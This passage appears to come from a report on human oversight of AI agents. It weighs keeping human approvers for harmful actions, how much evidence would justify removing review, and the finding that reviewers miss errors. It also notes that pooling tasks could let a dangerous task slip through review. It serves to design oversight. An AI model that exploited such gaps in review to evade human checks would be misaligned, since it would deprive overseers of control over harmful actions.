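A reasonable rule would require a person to approve actions that could cause grave harm until the company has made the harm reversible or found a way to test the replacement without waiting for disasters. Requiring approval forever would be too strong if the tasks change or better evidence becomes possible. The arithmetic supports keeping the reviewer for now, since no team can collect enough evidence to show that removal is safe. But a reviewer who misses half the errors, or 95% of them, is poor protection against a disaster. Rather than rely on the reviewer alone, the company would do better to deny agents the permission, or to delay the action so that somebody can cancel it.

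Others would decide task by task, and several results support this. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed the hidden fault in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company therefore can't tell from an agent's average accuracy how much review the agent needs.

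Dividing the work leaves less evidence for each task. If the team splits its 10,000 weekly actions equally among ten tasks, each task needs 30 weeks to reach 30,000. The team will be tempted to combine tasks, but a dangerous one could then pass because its results are pooled with thousands of harmless actions. The team can reasonably combine tasks that use the same model and tools, can fail in similar ways, and would do similar harm. It should choose the groups before collecting any results, and the independent approver should check its choices.
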